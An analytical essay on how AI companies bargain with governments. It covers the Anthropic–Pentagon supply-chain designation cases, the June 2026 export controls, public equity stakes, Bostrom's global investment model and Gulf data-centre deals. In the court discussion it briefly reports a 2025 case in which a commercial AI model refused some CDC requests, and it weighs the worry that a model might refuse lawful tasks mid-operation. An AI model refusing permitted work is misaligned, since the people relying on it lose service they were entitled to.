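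In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a rival hours after losing a customer, so his judgement deserves somewhat less weight. Anthropic's own limits were purely contractual, and OpenAI might have got weaker wording but better tools. Which arrangement restrains the Pentagon more depends on what the safety layer can block and who can switch it off.

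The different outcomes make sense as bargaining. If the Pentagon had no immediate plans for either use, both companies were offering it nearly the same service. The Pentagon mainly wanted the final say. OpenAI could easily concede that if it trusted existing law to provide most of the limits on those uses, while Anthropic objected on surveillance because it considered existing law inadequate. OpenAI's timing also helped, since the Pentagon had just lost a supplier and had a strong interest in showing that a responsible company could accept its terms.

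### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

By then, the government had dropped its most alarming argument, Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic had presented undisputed evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, that an installed model does not change by itself, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model. Lin replied that many suppliers of defense software could do the same, and that Anthropic was unique only in having asked questions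 and criticized the Pentagon in public.

Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and he did not. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Lin left the Pentagon free to end the relationship by lawful means and choose another supplier.

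The company did worse at the federal appeals court in Washington, which directly hears challenges under the second law. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend that designation while the case was pending. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active conflict. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

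On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and the majority held that this counts as manipulation. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but he thought the law applied to a supplier's actions regardless of its motives.

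| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on Pentagon purchases for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
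| Due process | Anthropic was entitled to notice beforehand | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | Blocks that designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon |

The courts disagreed about free speech even though they were looking at the same events, so the different wording of the two laws does not explain the disagreement. The majority in Washington noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and that the Pentagon acted only after the company refused its terms. Lin noted that the two limits had also been in place for years without trouble, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

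Both courts may be partly right. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, because the Pentagon had tolerated the company's opinions before. It does not explain why the government also told civilian agencies to drop Anthropic, or why Hegseth told contractors to end unrelated business with it. The posts announcing those orders attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance". Only Lin was reviewing those wider orders, but the two courts still disagree about the designation itself, which she also found retaliatory.

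Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor with an unwelcome but lawful restriction must agree "to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

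Henderson has the stronger argument about how far the ruling could reach. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* observes that the government could now designate a software company for being able to cut off customers who do not pay, or for being able to send out updates. Nearly every frontier AI company also trains its models to refuse some requests. If OpenAI's safety layer blocks a task the Pentagon wants done, the majority's reasoning would seem to apply to OpenAI as well.

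On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary while Congress's own words point to other threats. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

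The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the exclusion applies, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat it as binding.

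### How good was each side's case?

Elected officials answer to the public for how the country fights, and commanders need to know that their equipment will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. His argument does not require Anthropic to have bad motives, because a model's refusal to act could make a missile defense system fail whether a saboteur or a conscientious engineer trained the model.

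There is a little evidence for this worry. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Refusals by the military version during an operation would be much stronger evidence, but Lin found no sign that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with a military operation. Testing before use also reduces the risk, although no tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in a war.

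Anthropic's case rests on a supplier's ordinary freedom to decide what it sells and to criticize its customers. The Pentagon awarded the July 2025 agreement while both limits were in force. When the Pentagon changed its mind, Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that refuses to sell something and offers to help its customer leave is not seizing control of the armed forces, which is what Hegseth accused Anthropic of doing.

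These two arguments conflict only over what the Pentagon may demand from everyone else, since even Lin would have allowed it to stop using Claude itself. The Pentagon's best argument is that ending its own contract would leave Claude inside the products and services that its contractors supply. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which may well include much of what contractors buy from Anthropic.

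The Pentagon had a reasonable case for keeping Claude out of its contractors' military work, but no good case for telling them to stop using it for everything else. The 2018 law was a doubtful way to impose even the narrower ban. A more basic objection to both sides is that a procurement contract may be the wrong place to settle how a democracy uses AI in war.

### The export-control order of June 2026

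Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on both, and by the next morning they were unavailable to users worldwide. Talks between the company and the government failed at first. Trusted partners then regained access before the general public did, and the government removed the controls on 30 June.

The order came only ten days after Trump signed the executive order on testing models before release, which disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Export controls gave the government a power similar to licensing after models were released.

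The events fit more than one motive. Security concerns would explain why trusted partners came first, since the June executive order was also meant to give defenders early access. They do less to explain why the government waited until the models were public, unless officials learned something new in those three days. A wish to pressure Anthropic would fit the timing somewhat better, because the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation of the company on 3 June.

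But other parts of the government had been on good terms with Anthropic for months. Lin's order describes "productive and constructive" talks in April between Amodei and senior White House officials about an earlier Mythos model. A government that mainly wanted to punish the company would also have had little reason to stop after eighteen days. Officials may have supported the order for different reasons, and the sequence of events alone cannot show which mattered most.

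The shutdown threatened a much more important part of the business than the Pentagon contract. At May's rate, Anthropic's revenue was about $129 million a day. If a fifth of this depended on the two new models, eighteen days without them would have cost the company about $460 million, more than twice the maximum value of the two-year Pentagon agreement. The actual loss was probably smaller if many customers went back to older models, but it would have grown every day.

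The harm to the government grew more slowly. It lost some goodwill abroad because the shutdown alarmed foreign governments and customers, and agencies that wanted the new models had to wait. When delay hurts one side much more than the other, that side usually has to concede more. That could help explain why this dispute ended in weeks while the one with the Pentagon has lasted most of the year.

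Going to court would have helped Anthropic little, even if it had a good case. In March it got its first ruling against the Pentagon 17 days after suing, which is fast for a court. An equally fast ruling in June would have come at about the time the government lifted the controls anyway.

### Substitutes, threats and courts

Neither side had to give in over the Pentagon contract, because the Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had many other customers. In June, however, Anthropic had no substitute for the government's permission. Whether each side had an alternative mattered more than the size of the stake.

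Whether a government can find a substitute also depends on the product. It can exclude a supplier of ordinary AI services fairly easily, but it will make exceptions for a supplier whose model nobody else can match. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, yet he allowed up to six months to replace Claude. By April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model.

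Hegseth's threats did not win him the better deal that Nash's theory would predict, perhaps because the ultimatum became public. A company that gives in while its staff, customers and rivals are watching can expect more ultimatums. Hegseth also could not easily back down once he had set a deadline. The same threat might have worked better in private.

Lin protected Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with contractors' non-military projects, but neither court could restore the company's bargain with the Pentagon or make the Pentagon trust it. The Washington ruling may matter more for other suppliers, because it makes it easier for the government to punish a refusal. Suppliers may now accept terms that they would have contested in 2025, which would be hard to detect because no dispute would arise.

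These two fights are a poor basis for general rules. They involved the same company and the same administration within five months of each other, and the first probably influenced how both sides behaved in the second. Anthropic was also unusual because it had strong convictions about these particular limits and its revenue was growing fast enough for it to turn down a large customer. A smaller company with the same convictions might have signed.

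Public disputes are also a biased sample of negotiations. By May, eight other technology companies had reached agreements with the Pentagon for classified work without a comparable public dispute. Some may have asked for limits and quietly received them, while others may have dropped their requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell how often bargaining fails without knowing what those companies asked for and what they gave up.

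## Would public ownership or a joint project work better than a contract?

A contract leaves a company and a government as separate parties, and either can still refuse the other. Several proposals would tie them more closely by giving the public shares in AI companies, selling shares to investors worldwide, or moving the work into a joint project. Closer ties could give both sides more reason to want the same outcome and make their promises more reliable. They could also make the government a worse regulator, because it would partly be regulating itself.

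### A minority stake for the public

In early July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the US government 5% of the company. That stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion (Ziady, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). By November, investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026), so 5% would now be worth $62.5 billion.

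Altman wants the other leading American developers to give up a 5% stake as well. The companies would donate the shares to a fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests some of the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Creating the new fund might require an act of Congress.

An unnamed source said that Anthropic and the Trump administration had not discussed the government taking a stake in the company, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to Reuters' *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and equity sharing only as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment. Amodei has suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, according to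 Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

The talks have produced no announced deal. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI companies, but when asked about taking shares in them he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He said much the same about Nvidia in late November. His advisers have disagreed about where the shares would go. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored putting them in "Trump Accounts" (investment accounts for children), while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

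Trump's model is Intel, the American chipmaker. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, and by the following May the stake was worth more than $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026). But Intel needed the money and had little room to negotiate, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*, while OpenAI can raise billions elsewhere. The news outlet SAN compares the Intel deal with two others from 2025. The table adds OpenAI's idea and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders.

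| Deal or proposal | Share of the company | Power over its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9%, for $8.9 billion | No board seat; may buy another 5% if Intel loses majority control of its chip manufacturing |
| MP Materials, a rare-earth miner | About 15%, for $400 million | Largest shareholder, with a ten-year right to buy more |
| U.S. Steel | None | A "golden share", which gives a veto over plant closures and other major decisions |
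| OpenAI's proposal | 5% of each leading AI company, donated | Not announced |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of large AI companies, as a one-time tax | Votes and board seats |

Shares without votes bring in money but give the government no control over the company. The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government control without a share of the profits. If the public mainly wants a say over dangerous models, a veto over certain releases would be more useful than a 5% share of the profits.

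Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would require AI companies with annual sales above $200 million to pay a tax in shares. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate its members from a list that Congress provides. LPE Project argues that the tax would be lawful, citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Roll Call (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

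### The regulator as shareholder

Suppose a safety rule would reduce a company's value by $10 billion and save the public budget $4 billion, perhaps by preventing cyberattacks on public hospitals. A government with a 5% stake would lose $0.5 billion on its shares and come out $3.5 billion ahead, while one with a 50% stake would lose $5 billion and end up $1 billion worse off. The government would lose money overall if its stake were above 40%, which is the public saving divided by the company's loss.

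Corporate tax lowers that threshold because it already gives the state a share in profits. At the federal rate of 21%, if investors lose $10 billion in after-tax profits, the company's pre-tax profits have fallen by about $12.7 billion, and the Treasury loses the other $2.7 billion. After that loss, a government with no shares still gains $1.3 billion from the rule, and one with a 5% stake gains $0.8 billion. The threshold falls from 40% to about 13%. The effect is weaker for a company that is still losing money, since it may not pay much tax for years.

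This conflict of interest isn't entirely bad, because it can discourage poor rules. A rule that costs a company $10 billion and saves the government $4 billion, with no other benefits, looks like a poor rule. A government without a stake might pass it anyway because somebody else pays. The conflict is harmful when most of a rule's benefits go to people outside the government. If the same rule also spared private citizens $9 billion in losses, it would be worth having. But a government that owned half the company and looked only at its own accounts would still see a loss, because its $5 billion share of the cost would exceed the $4 billion it saved.

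Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, expect public ownership to make governments loosen rules and suppress competition to protect their investment. They point to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that Norway's government has held back on climate action because it depends on those companies. They would rather tax AI, for instance by taxing data centers' energy use.

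Norway is a weaker example than it looks because its government taxes oil profits at 78% and would still have a large financial interest in oil if its fund sold all its oil shares. Taxes create the same kind of conflict of interest as shares. For example, a tax on data centers' energy use would give the government a reason to want more data centers. Any method of sharing AI's profits gives the government some interest in them, and the size of that interest probably matters more than its legal form.

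A public stake large enough to help households could also give politicians a reason to weaken safety rules. Sanders's office values his proposed 50% stake at $7 trillion, or roughly $20,600 for each of about 340 million Americans. A fund that paid out 4% a year would give each person about $820 annually. A 5% stake in the same companies would pay about $82. Few politicians would weaken a safety rule to protect an $82 payment, but some might do so to protect $820, because voters would notice if it shrank.

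State and local pension funds already have this problem on a smaller scale. They owned between $578 billion and $707 billion of AI-related shares in June 2026, according to UA.News' *Пенсійні фонди мають до $706,6 млрд в акціях ШІ*. Nvidia's share price fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November. If California's largest public pension fund kept the Nvidia shares it had in June, their value dropped from about $11 billion to $5.8 billion.

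Fortune (2026) raises a related objection, calling a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". The objection is fair if the government buys new shares, but donated shares give the companies no cash. The danger with a donation comes later, if a company gets into trouble and the government has to decide whether to let the public's investment fail.

### Would a stake stop either side from cheating?

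A 5% stake gives the government little reason to treat a company well. On the rough estimate in the previous section, eighteen days of export controls could have cost Anthropic $460 million in revenue. Five percent of that is $23 million, too little to sway an official worried about national security.

A stake may even make the government want more. When Intel's chief executive agreed to hand over 10%, Trump thought he "should have asked for more", as he told Fortune. This is another example of the obsolescing bargain, although here the government wanted better terms almost immediately. The Next Web reads OpenAI's offer as a hedge against Sanders's 50%. The hedge is uncertain because accepting 5% would not stop a later Congress from taking the rest of the 50%. Voters who receive a small dividend might be satisfied, or they might want a larger one.

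A passive stake also does not protect the public from the company. If an AI company dropped its safety commitments, a shareholder without votes could only sell its shares, and a government would find that awkward if it had promised to hold them for its citizens.

### Bostrom's open global investment model

A company with many influential owners might be harder to mistreat than one that has given a small stake to a single government. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, builds a proposal on this idea. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher best known for the book *Superintelligence*, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. His model has five parts:

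1. One or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors all over the world.
2. Legal and political protections reduce the risk of expropriation, meaning that a government takes the company or its profits.
3. The companies adopt stronger corporate governance than usual, such as boards that meet more often and have their own staff for oversight.
4. They work under rules that the host government sets, or in a partnership with it.
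5. Countries add international agreements as far as they can.

Bostrom would let even rival powers buy shares in an AI company, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. A Chinese investor who owned part of an American company would have a little less reason to want it to fail. Bostrom thinks this might make rivals race somewhat less hard, though not enough to give up their own projects.

The protections against expropriation are the most original part of the model. Leaders would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalize the company or single it out for punitive taxes. The company would keep some of its data centers and model weights abroad. Several foreign governments might also hold cryptographic keys to the American data centers, which would shut down unless enough of those governments kept approving their operation. Politicians and wealthy investors would own shares too,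 so they would lose money in a seizure. Porfirio Díaz protected Mexico's banks in much the same way, and Bostrom compares this shared ownership to multinationals bringing in prominent local families as co-investors.

Moving assets abroad would reduce a government's temptation to seize the company. In the earlier example based on the oil study, the relationship had to be worth at least 60 to a government that could seize 100. If 40% of the assets were out of its reach, the relationship would have to be worth only 36.

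But the government has to allow these protections. The US government already uses export controls to decide where advanced chips and models can go, and it can limit foreign ownership of companies that matter to national security. The Pentagon seems very unlikely to rely on a data center that a group of foreign governments could switch off. The more important a company becomes, the more it needs the protections and the less likely it is to get them, so it would have to secure them early.

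Bostrom's proposal also leaves the host government free to block products or halt development, because he wants someone to be able to stop a dangerous AI model. The protections would therefore not have helped against the June export controls, which took two models off the market without taking anyone's property.

### Who could buy shares, and who would govern?

Bostrom responds to the objection that poor people cannot afford shares by arguing that a national project would leave out even more people. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If every American had an equal stake in a nationalized project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's population would have nothing.

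Bostrom's result depends on whom he counts. Among Americans alone, the nationalized project would score 0, whereas the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares. An American voter could reasonably prefer the nationalized project, even though it is less equal by Bostrom's figures. His doubt that a national project would give every citizen an equal say is more convincing.

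Shareholders would not have an equal say either. Bostrom imagines three kinds of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If these made up 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% of the shares, the holders of the thousand-vote shares would get 0.1% of the profits and about 35% of the votes, while the one-vote shareholders would get 90% of the profits and about 31% of the votes. He suggests giving the shares with the most votes to founders and other key parties. This would help a company keep its mission but leave most owners with little influence.

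Many people would also own their shares through a fund that votes on their behalf. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. He likens them to elected representatives, which is generous, because most people choose an index fund for its fees and don't know how it votes.

Today's industry already resembles the model in some ways. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet, Google's parent, or in Meta, although insiders control both. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until at least 2027 but is working with banks to sell shares to ordinary investors before then. Investors from countries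 on bad terms with Washington are mostly limited to indirect holdings, although their participation might do the most to reduce rivalry.

Politicians who owned shares would have a personal version of the government's conflict of interest. Suppose a senator owns $500,000 of shares in a company worth $1.25 trillion. A safety rule that cost the company $10 billion would cost the senator $4,000, while seizure without compensation would cost the full $500,000. The shares therefore give the senator a strong reason to oppose a seizure and only a weak one to oppose an ordinary safety rule, which is roughly what Bostrom wants. But if the government had to stop development for a year in an emergency and the share price halved, the senator would lose $250,000, and so would have a strong reason to oppose the pause when the public most needed an impartial decision.

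### A joint project

Bostrom thinks AI could change too quickly for ordinary rule-making. The company might then need government representatives inside it or a board that oversees it continuously, and at the extreme it could become a public-private partnership. At that point his model would be close to a joint project.

A joint project would put the leading companies' computing power, researchers and models under one direction. Supporters of a national version usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Supporters of an international version point to CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states run together, or to Intelsat, a treaty organization that built a global satellite network.

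A single project would be easier to guard against thieves than half a dozen companies. It could also slow down to test a dangerous model without being overtaken by a domestic competitor, though foreign rivals might still overtake it. In theory, merging the government and the companies also removes the hold-up problem between them. But researchers could still resign, so the government would have to bargain with hundreds of scientists instead of a few company boards.

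The main drawback of a joint project is that it removes people who can say no. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the dispute reached two courts and the newspapers. An employee of a secret government project who had the same objection could resign quietly or risk prison by leaking. The regulator would also be weaker, because it would be judging a model that its own government had built and wanted to use.

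Secrecy would make abuses of power in a public or joint project harder to prevent. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Abuses of power have also often been stopped by people refusing to cooperate. AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, so a leader who controlled it would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

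Supporters of a joint project reasonably reply that a private company with the same technology would be no safer. Voters cannot remove its board, and its founders may hold most of the shareholder votes. Congress could write a charter for a public project, control its budget and appoint inspectors. The disagreement is partly about whether those checks would survive a crisis. The Manhattan Project suggests that they might not, although it was a wartime program and a peacetime one might be more open.

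An allied project would at least give other governments a check on Washington. Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their investment and use, but some decisions needed a larger majority, and a second body gave every country one vote. Suppose the United States had 55% of the votes in an AI version and major decisions needed two-thirds. It would need support from allies holding about another 12%. Their votes would protect them much less if all the data centers were in the United States, because Washington could ignore the vote.

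International projects have their own problems. Bostrom thinks that one modeled on CERN would be slow to set up and would struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world. It would not eliminate competitors either. For example, the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built Intersputnik to rival Intelsat, an international satellite organization.

A government could also build its own model and leave the companies alone. Sanders and Schneier call this a public option and cite Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built on public supercomputers. Apertus is far more open than the leading commercial models but performs less well. A good enough public model would give the government a better alternative to a contract, without requiring it to share in the companies' profits. Matching the leading models would be very expensive, but many public services may not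 need the best model.

### Control by small steps

Washington may never choose any of these forms. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke argue that a government's concerns about AI will grow as the technology becomes more important to national security. Each concern is fairly specific, such as theft of model weights or a foreign army's access to them, and officials can address most concerns with a rule, a contract or a veto, so they have little need for a full takeover. Their control builds up over time as they add measures to deal with new concerns.

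Bostrom notes that the US government has a great deal of control over defense companies such as Lockheed Martin, though it typically owns no shares in them. It is their main customer, decides which of their employees may see classified information, places its own staff in their factories, restricts their foreign owners and can order them to put its work first.

In AI, the government has used several such levers since the start of 2026. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reports that a January rule requires part of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China to go to the US government. In June the White House asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of government-approved partners. In November Nvidia's board removed Jensen Huang as chief executive and reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly because of heavy lobbying from the White House. If so, the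 government influenced the choice of chief executive at a company in which it owned no stake.

Not all of the steps have increased government control. The government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models after eighteen days, and Trump's June order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Cheng and Katzke seem to be right about the method, but the steady increase in control they expected is harder to see. So far the administration has intervened often in individual companies' affairs while avoiding general rules.

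That combination is difficult for a company, because under general rules it would at least know what to expect. Gradual control gives the government no financial stake in the companies, which helps keep regulators independent. But it does little to build trust, because a company that gives in to one demand has no assurance about the next.

A government that owned 5% of OpenAI could still impose export controls, delay a model or lobby the board, so a public stake would not solve this problem by itself. Under Bostrom's model, by contrast, the government would give up some of its powers in return for what it gets. OpenAI could ask for something similar, such as a contractual promise of compensation if Congress later imposes a confiscatory tax. The *Winstar* ruling suggests that courts might award damages if the government broke such a promise, but only if the wording was very clear, because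 judges are reluctant to find that a government has bargained away its power to tax.

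## How do companies bargain with governments outside their home country?

A frontier AI company that makes a deal with a foreign government also needs its home government's permission, so the bargain has three sides. The host government wants access to good models and some computing capacity on its territory. The company wants sites, energy, capital or customers. The home government may contribute little, but it can block the deal by refusing to let chips or models leave the country.

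Few countries can avoid bargaining on these terms. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty top-ranked foundation models (large general-purpose models) come from those two countries. Almost every other country gets its frontier AI through cloud services and programming interfaces.

### How the home government's veto weakens a promise

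Suppose a host government spends 100 on land, buildings and power lines for an American company's data center. It expects a benefit worth 25 at the end of every year that the service continues. With a discount factor of 0.9, those benefits are worth 225 today if the service never stops. Now suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that the home government ends the service for good before that year's benefit arrives. Each further year then multiplies the value of the benefit by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the total is

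25 × 0.72/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 64.

The host would lose money even though the company intends to keep its word. The host should build only if the yearly chance of a shutdown is below about 11%.

The company could insure the host against a shutdown. In this example, a promise to pay the host about 56 would let the project break even. But the order that caused the shutdown might also cut the company's income just as several hosts asked for their money, and contracts commonly excuse a supplier whose government has made the service illegal. A promise from the home government would be worth more, because that government controls the risk. But it has a commitment problem too, and a foreign host would have trouble enforcing the promise.

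Washington's veto has some advantages for the company. A host that seized an American data center would probably get no more American chips, which gives the company some protection against the obsolescing bargain. The company can also turn down an awkward request by pointing out that Washington would never allow it.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At full capacity, it could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). G42, a state-backed AI company, is building it with American partners that include OpenAI. The UAE's AI minister has put the cost at more than $30 billion. Cabral (2026) calculates in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister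 says* that this is 50% above the first forecast.

The UAE was to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with G42 keeping 20% and American companies taking the rest, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The White House said that in return the UAE would invest in American data centers at least as large as its own and bring its security rules closer to American ones, as Fast Company Middle East reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters that American companies would operate the Abu Dhabi data centers, and later wrote in a post that Washington would authorize such centers abroad only if they worked with operators and cloud providers it had approved (The National, 2025).

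The first approvals were much smaller than the quota. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced chips. For G42, this was roughly a third of its original annual share. Both companies must meet security and reporting requirements, and the department monitors their compliance.

In the oil concessions, the foreign company sank its money first, whereas the host is sinking much of the money in Abu Dhabi. Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organization RAND, estimated that the campus could power 2.5 million chips. Filling it would take five years at 500,000 chips a year, and Washington could stop or renegotiate deliveries at any point. This resembles the staged investment that oil companies used to protect themselves, except that the home government sets the pace.

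The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists many commitments, nearly all of them made by the UAE. G42 is testing a system that shows American officials in real time who is using its American chips. G42's 2024 partnership with Microsoft, worth $1.5 billion, came with binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The embassy mentions no compensation if the United States stops deliveries. In July 2026, the United States moved the UAE into A:5, an export-control category for its most trusted partners, but a later administration could reverse that.

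The UAE's best protection is probably its money, because a company that needs its host's capital has a good reason to lobby Washington on the host's behalf. The UAE has committed $1.4 trillion to the partnership. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, state investors and energy companies, while funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

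However, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says that his country is "not hedging" and has chosen American technology. A buyer that has given up other suppliers has worse alternatives if negotiations fail. The UAE may have had to accept this to get the chips at all.

The table compares the Gulf deals with Europe's position. The entries on remedies are partly inferences from what the parties have published.

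| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Who can cut it off | What the host can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | G42 owns its own clusters; American companies presumably own theirs | Washington, by stopping chips or giving orders to American operators; the operators themselves | Withhold power, land or investment; no published right to compensation |
| Humain's chip purchases | Humain | Washington, by refusing further chips | Keep using the chips it has; invest elsewhere |
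| European use of American models | Mostly the American companies and their cloud suppliers | Washington or the AI company | Protest, regulate or switch supplier |

Owning the chips gives a host country some security, because it can run other models on them if an American company withdraws. A customer that only rents access keeps nothing if that access is shut off.

### Europe after the June controls

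The export controls of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, Fried writes. The European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

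Washington reportedly lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards and to let the US government see future models before their release. European governments had no part in that agreement, although it determined whether their citizens could use the models. In July the European Commission conceded in an action plan that other countries develop most frontier AI and often use opaque processes to decide who gets it (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

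Europeans have since sought a guarantee of access but have not received one. G7 leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models, but diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains and critical minerals.

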